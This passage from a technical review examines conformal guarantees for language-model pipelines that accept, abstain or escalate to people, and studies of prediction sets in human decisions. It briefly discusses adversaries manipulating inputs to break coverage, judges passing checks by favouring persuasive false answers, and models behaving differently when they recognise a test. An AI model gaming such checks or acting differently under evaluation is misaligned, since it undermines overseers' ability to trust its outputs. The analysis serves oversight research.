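Weighting the calibration cases by density ratios cannot fix this, because the questions have not changed and every ratio is therefore 1. An operator could instead treat the other models' answers as part of the input. The ratios would then be valid only if the distribution of those answers stayed fixed, but an adversary can change the answers after the operator has estimated the ratios.

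Other standard repairs have limits too:

- **A separate threshold for each model:** one model kept 90% coverage, but the other three had between 61% and 74%.
- **A higher threshold:** the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer fell by 0.75 on average. An M large enough for such changes would put almost every option in the set.
- **Calibration under the same influence:** coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The operator also needs calibration data from the condition that the adversary will create.

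The effect varied between models. For Gemma-2-9B, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 0.15 on average. Greater size did not prevent the effect in the one larger model tested, Qwen2.5-32B, whose coverage fell to 63%. These are not the strongest models of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how far coverage would fall for a current frontier model. Hu and Su also found that outside influence can make a model confident in a wrong answer, so that a system designed to escalate uncertain cases acts on the answer instead.

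### Small changes in the average

If coverage falls by 40 percentage points in a tenth of cases and stays the same elsewhere, overall coverage falls by 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. Hu and Su observed a 40-point fall in the affected tenth, while overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%.

An operator could easily miss such a change. With 100 randomly chosen labelled cases, the standard error of measured coverage is about 3 percentage points. The operator would need roughly 400 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 86%, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

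An attack can raise the average loss by a much larger proportion than it lowers coverage. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 100 in the tenth of cases that the attack affects and 1 elsewhere, and coverage is 90% in both groups before the attack. The average loss per case is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.09. If coverage in the affected tenth drops to 50%, the average loss rises to 5.09, almost five times as much.

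### Whether long-run guarantees help

Adjusting the error level online limits the number of misses for any sequence of cases, including one that an adversary chooses. However, this guarantee doesn't account for how much harm each miss does. Hu and Su mention online methods as a possible fix but did not test them.

Suppose a miss by the prediction set causes a loss of 100 in 50 of 1,000 decisions and a loss of 1 in the rest. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, online adjustment guarantees at most 111 misses. If 100 misses are spread evenly, five fall on high-loss decisions and the total loss is 595. If an adversary causes misses in all 50 high-loss decisions and 61 others, the total loss is 5,061, which also satisfies the guarantee.

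Controlling the average loss instead of the number of misses can still let most costly decisions go wrong. Suppose a costly miss counts as 1, an ordinary one counts as 0.01, and the target for the average loss is 1%. With the settings used earlier for Lekeufack and colleagues' controller, the average may exceed the target by 3 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. The total loss can then reach 40, so 40 of the 50 costly decisions could go wrong.

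Adjusting a separate error level for the high-stakes decisions gives better protection. With the same 10% target and step size, at most 5 + 11 = 16 of the 50 sets can miss. A step size of 0.05 lowers the limit to 8 but makes the sets vary more from one decision to the next. The operator has to know which decisions are high-stakes before making them and, as with any online adjustment, learn the true outcomes afterwards.

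## Guarantees in pipelines that accept, abstain or escalate to people

In a typical pipeline, a model answers each question and a score estimates how likely the answer is to be right. To avoid acting on doubtful answers, the pipeline accepts only those with high scores and escalates the rest to a stronger model or a person. If neither is available, it abstains.

Papers on these pipelines give guarantees that limit errors, but they count errors in different ways. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The pipeline accepts 200 of the answers, of which 50 are wrong.

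| Error rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and wrong, as a share of all cases | 50/1,000 | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of accepted answers | 50/200 | 25% |
| Accepted, as a share of wrong answers | 50/300 | 17% |

The first two rates are easy to confuse because both are called risk. A limit on the first suits an operator who needs to limit total harm, such as refunds per 1,000 orders. Someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted answer needs a limit on the second. If the pipeline accepts a fifth of its cases, a 5% limit on the first rate allows the second to reach 25%, by the bound for selected cases.

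The third rate describes the filter, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a filter accepts 15% of wrong answers and half of the right ones. If 30% of the model's answers are wrong, errors make up 11% of accepted answers. On a harder task where 90% are wrong, errors make up 73% of accepted answers, even with the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

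### Judges that agree with human raters

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two outputs people would prefer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, limit the second error rate for such judges. Among the comparisons that the pipeline accepts, the judge must agree with human raters at least, say, 90% of the time. They choose the confidence threshold as follows:

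1. Collect comparisons that people have already judged, and start with a very high threshold.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people among the calibration cases above the threshold.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

With a 10% limit on the disagreement rate and 90% confidence, a threshold with 200 calibration cases above it passes only if the judge disagrees with people in at most 14 of them, or 7%. If the true rate were 10%, 14 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 9% of the time. Even if the judge never disagrees with people, a threshold needs at least 22 cases above it to pass.

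Testing many thresholds usually requires a correction for the extra chances of a lucky result, but this procedure needs none because it tests them in a fixed order. It can end at a threshold with too many disagreements only if the highest such threshold passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%. The guarantee therefore holds for at least 90% of calibration samples, not just on average over them.

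The same method sets thresholds for a cascade, in which a cheap model judges first and a more expensive one takes over if the first is not confident enough. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old models now, and calibrated on 500 comparisons in each of 1,000 random splits.

| | Summaries of Reddit posts | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 90% | 85% |
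| Comparisons accepted | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Accepted judgments made by GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |

The confidence bound accounted for most of the difference. On the summaries, the researchers also tested GPT-4 alone, with the lowest threshold that kept the observed disagreement within the limit. This accepted 57.7% of comparisons, slightly more than the cascade, but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. That is roughly as expected, since a threshold that only just passes on the calibration data is about as likely to be too low as too high.

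The pipeline estimates its confidence with a method called "simulated annotators". The judge answers the same question several times, each time after seeing a few past choices by a different human rater, and the method averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4, this reduced the expected calibration error on the summaries from 0.196 to 0.039. With random choices in place of the raters' real ones, the error still fell to 0.079, so most of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people.

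The repeated questions also cost money. On the chatbot data with an 85% target, the cascade cost 35% less than a single GPT-4 call when it used one simulated annotator, but nearly three times as much when it used five. It accepted 60.9% of comparisons with one and 63.2% with five, so one is probably enough for most purposes.

The researchers also tested the method under distribution shift by calibrating it on answers from some chatbots and testing it on answers from others. It still met the targets in more than 90% of splits, but all the answers came from one collection of conversations.

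### Budgets for accepted errors

Two methods from 2026 limit the first error rate, the share of all cases that the pipeline accepts and gets wrong. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the calibration debates in which the models were about as confident as they are now. It takes the share of those debates that had the right answer and subtracts allowances for sampling error and for differences between the debates. The system acts if the result is high enough, and defers to a person if no round meets that threshold.

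The budget β for wrong actions has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ is the probability that the calibration data are misleading, α is the error rate allowed when the system acts, and ε allows for information about the debate that the two confidence measures leave out. Because α applies in each situation where the system acts, the method also limits the error rate among accepted answers to α + ε + δ/p, where p is the share of cases in which the system acts. With δ = 3%, α = 5%, ε = 2% and p = 20%, this limit is 22%. Dividing the sum of δ, α and ε (10%) by p would give 50%.

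The guarantee assumes that the allowance for differences between debates is large enough and that ε covers the missing information. Data cannot fully verify either assumption. The researchers set ε to 2% and ran checks that could reveal if this was clearly too small.

In tests on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the system acted on 84% of questions and was right on 96% of those. The researchers present its use of only 9% of its error budget as evidence of safety, but a system that never deferred would also have met the budget easily. The budget was 33%, and the models were wrong on only 8% of questions when they answered all of them. A system that never deferred would also have easily met the budget on the other five benchmarks.

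The budgets are this large partly because of the method. With the paper's settings, the allowance for sampling error is at least 7.6 percentage points, so the system cannot act at all with a budget below about 12.7%. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to accept the same share of cases, was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method is useful because it sets the threshold from a declared budget instead of by trial and error. This argument would be more persuasive if the budgets required some deferral.

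*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget for accepted errors among the models in a cascade. Each question is accepted by at most one model, so the models' shares of accepted errors add up exactly to the total. The method fixes the thresholds and budgets, then tests on fresh data whether each model meets the usual condition for conformal risk control. With 318 fresh cases and a budget of 15%, a model may accept at most 46 wrong answers. If any model fails, the operator doesn't use the cascade, and the test identifies which model failed. The guarantee holds on average over the data used for this test.

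When no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the answer with the highest confidence. The user receives it like any other, but the method does not count it as accepted, so its loss is zero even if the answer is wrong. A cascade that returned every answer this way would have an accepted error rate of zero, whatever its accuracy.

The main comparison used an error budget of 45%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smallest model was wrong 25% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have met that budget. The cascade's accepted error rate was 16.7%, compared with 18.0% for a method that tests only the total. With 300 test questions, the difference is four answers, too few to establish an improvement.

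### Checking the cheap check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline with two kinds of check. A cheap check gives every answer a score, and an expensive one, such as a human inspection, can determine whether an answer is correct. The pipeline can accept an answer, reject it or send it to the expensive check. The method limits both the share of wrong answers accepted without the expensive check and the share of right answers rejected without it.

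If the scores are calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds. Suppose the expensive check costs 1, and accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one costs 4. For an answer with probability w of being right, accepting has an expected cost of 4(1 − w) and rejecting has an expected cost of 4w. The pipeline should therefore accept above 75%, reject below 25% and run the expensive check in between. But calibrated scores don't guarantee savings. If half the answers are right and the cheap check scores every answer at 50%, the scores are calibrated, but every answer still needs the expensive check.

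The online version of the method needs neither calibrated scores nor any assumption about how the questions arise. It adjusts the thresholds whenever an expensive check reveals an error. It also audits a random share of the answers outside the doubtful range, because otherwise it could accept errors indefinitely without detecting them. With a 10% audit rate, each error found in an audit counts ten times, to account for errors in the answers that weren't audited.

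The guarantee is weak when few answers are audited. With a step size of 0.05, a 10% audit rate and 95% confidence, the share of wrong answers accepted may exceed the target by up to 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers. It can still exceed the target by 3 points after 100,000. The bound was loose in the experiments, where error rates settled near their 15% targets.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. Applying the resource-intensive check to every digit solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.3 such checks per puzzle. With both error targets at 1%, the method solved 43.1% with 2.9 of these checks, and with both at 10% it solved 39.0% with 1.2. The lighter check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the lighter check's scores were less decisive, and the method avoided fewer resource-intensive checks. It reached 60% accuracy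 with 2 of them per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

Kiyani and colleagues note that their thresholds depend only on the score, so the error rates are averages over all questions.

| Method | What it limits | Role of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Disagreement among accepted judgments | Human raters define the right answer, and abstained cases are outside the guarantee |
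| Wang and colleagues | Wrong actions among all cases | A person takes deferred cases, whose errors don't count |
| Sun and colleagues | Accepted errors among all cases | No human reviewer, and errors in fallback answers don't count |
| Kiyani and colleagues | Accepted answers among wrong ones, and rejected answers among right ones | The expensive check is always right |

### Why a set does not tell a person what to do

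When a system escalates a case to a person, it can include a prediction set to help them choose. The robots that ask for help did this with their lists of possible actions, and their guarantee relied on the person choosing correctly. Whether a set helps people choose correctly depends on how they use it.

Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that people may follow. Suppose a doctor believes a patient has a 50% chance of eczema, 40% of psoriasis and 10% of melanoma. A biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of melanoma is above 20%. A system with 90% coverage then reports the set {psoriasis, melanoma}.

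- **Checking a prior judgment:** the doctor gives the set a total probability of 90% and keeps the relative odds within it. Melanoma then has a probability of 18%, so there is no biopsy.
- **Treating the members as equally likely:** melanoma has a probability of 50%, so the doctor orders a biopsy.
- **Preparing for the worst:** the max-min rule leads to a biopsy if a missed melanoma is the worst outcome.
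- **Learning from past cases:** a doctor who knows how often melanoma occurred with this set can use that frequency, which may be above or below 20%.

Learning from past cases makes the best use of the set alone, but few doctors have such records.

The doctor may also know something that the model doesn't, such as how the patient's skin has changed. Even a calibrated probability then isn't the right one to act on, because it is calibrated only for the model's information. If the doctor knows nothing extra, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to give the best decisions, though a hospital may still want a doctor involved for liability reasons. What a human reviewer knows therefore matters as much as the form of the advice.

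### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested people with no help, with the model's three most likely labels, or with a conformal set that had about the same coverage as those three labels. Their preregistered main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of help and task. The tasks were naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences.

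On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their size showed how unsure the model was. The experiment cannot separate these two advantages, although the benefit was greatest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up with slightly larger sets, accuracy on emotions fell to 56.9%.

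On two of the tasks, people given prediction sets were still less accurate than the model's top answer alone, which was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task. People were also less accurate with the sets than without them on some objects that the model often misidentified. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed effects. In the study, 600 participants each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal set. The top-label and top-ten displays also showed the model's probabilities. Overall accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the conformal set.

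On hard but undistorted images, people reached 74% accuracy when the sets had eight labels on average and 53% when they had about 51 labels. On easy images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted, accuracy was 80% with sets and 90% with the top label. The sets helped most on hard corrupted images, but only in one of the two groups below.

| Help shown | Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Larger sets (91 labels on average) |
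|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

In both groups, 90% of the sets contained the right label, but people often failed to find it. The top label was almost always wrong on these images, and people who saw it did worse than those without help. Each group contained only ten images, so the exact figures may depend on which images the researchers picked.

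The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the first, sets rarely had more than a few labels, and the comparison display showed no probabilities. In the second, sets could have dozens of labels, and the researchers deliberately included many large sets. The sensible conclusion is that short sets help but very long ones often don't.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked whether people should be free to ignore the prediction set. In their study, 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about noisy images in 16 categories. One version of the system let participants choose only labels from the set, and the other let them choose any label. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

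People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at all competitive coverage levels. This is surprising, because the restriction forces an error whenever the set misses the right label. But participants evidently lost more accuracy by leaving sets that contained the right label than they gained by leaving sets that didn't. The participants were online volunteers identifying everyday objects. The result may not carry over to medicine, where a specialist with information that the model lacks would have better reasons to leave the set.

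The best coverage level also depends on the people choosing from the sets. A lower level gives smaller sets, but more of them leave out the right label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best level by testing different ones on real users. They assume that someone who finds the right label in a large set would also find it in a smaller one that includes it. One answer then gives information about many levels, so learning about all 120 possible levels takes roughly seven trials instead of 120. The assumption can't be tested directly, but on average people were more accurate with smaller sets unless the images were very easy.

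Straitouri, Artola Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, again found that limiting people's options improved their decisions, this time in interactive games rather than on single images. In the preregistered experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI whose probabilities were badly calibrated and often too cautious, a recalibrated one that was often nearly certain, or one that gave only a category. They then judged new cells without help. The paper concludes that the miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration. The best advice for immediate decisions may therefore not be the best for training reviewers.

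Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Hullman and colleagues object that a doctor who tests for melanoma may be making the right decision even if psoriasis is more likely. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how sets affect decisions in which some mistakes are much worse than others.

### Errors made by the reviewer

The error rate of the whole pipeline includes the reviewer's mistakes:

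total error = share accepted and wrong + share escalated × reviewer's error rate.

A stricter threshold can improve the guarantee on accepted cases but increase the pipeline's total errors if the reviewer becomes less accurate with more cases to handle. Suppose a pipeline accepts 600 of 1,000 cases and 5% of those are wrong, while the reviewer gets 5% of the other 400 wrong. That makes 30 errors plus 20, or 50 in total. A stricter threshold might accept only 400 cases, with 2% wrong, which is 8 errors. But if the reviewer gets 10% of the other 600 wrong through tiredness or haste, that adds 60 errors, for a total of 68.

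None of the four methods models how a reviewer's error rate changes with workload. The human experiments provide little evidence on this because their sessions were short. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took about 20 minutes, which is too short to show how people perform at the end of a shift. An operator would have to measure the effect of workload directly, for example by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal queue.

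Escalated cases are also harder than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments for each chatbot comparison. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority in comparisons the pipeline accepted, but only 81.5% did in those where it abstained. A single person handling the abstained cases would therefore disagree with the majority at least 18% of the time, while the pipeline's limit on such disagreement in that test was 10%.

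A judge can also agree with raters and still be wrong. The original chatbot data had only one human label per comparison, so the 85% target meant agreement with one person's preference. If people tend to prefer a persuasive but false answer, a judge can meet the target by choosing it too.

Errors that both the first check and the human reviewer would miss are especially hard to notice. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and 20 of them are convincing enough to pass both. The first check also accepts four of the other 80. By the reviewer's standard, only 80 answers are wrong and the pipeline accepts four of them, or 5%. It actually accepts 24 of the 100 wrong answers, or 24%. More audits by the same reviewer would not reveal the difference, because they would count only the errors that the reviewer recognizes.

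Reviewers may also defer to the model. In the image study, about half of the participants given conformal sets chose all their answers for the corrupted images from those sets. If a reviewer sees the model's answer and usually confirms it, escalation adds work but little independent judgment. Deference would be easier to measure if reviewers saw the model's answer only after making a first judgment.

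The calibration data can also be unrepresentative, because models that recognise a test may behave differently in it than in deployment. Random audits of real cases avoid this problem if the model cannot tell which cases the operator will audit. To cover the whole pipeline, the audits should include escalated cases and compare final decisions with a standard that doesn't depend on the usual reviewer, such as a later laboratory result or a panel of specialists.
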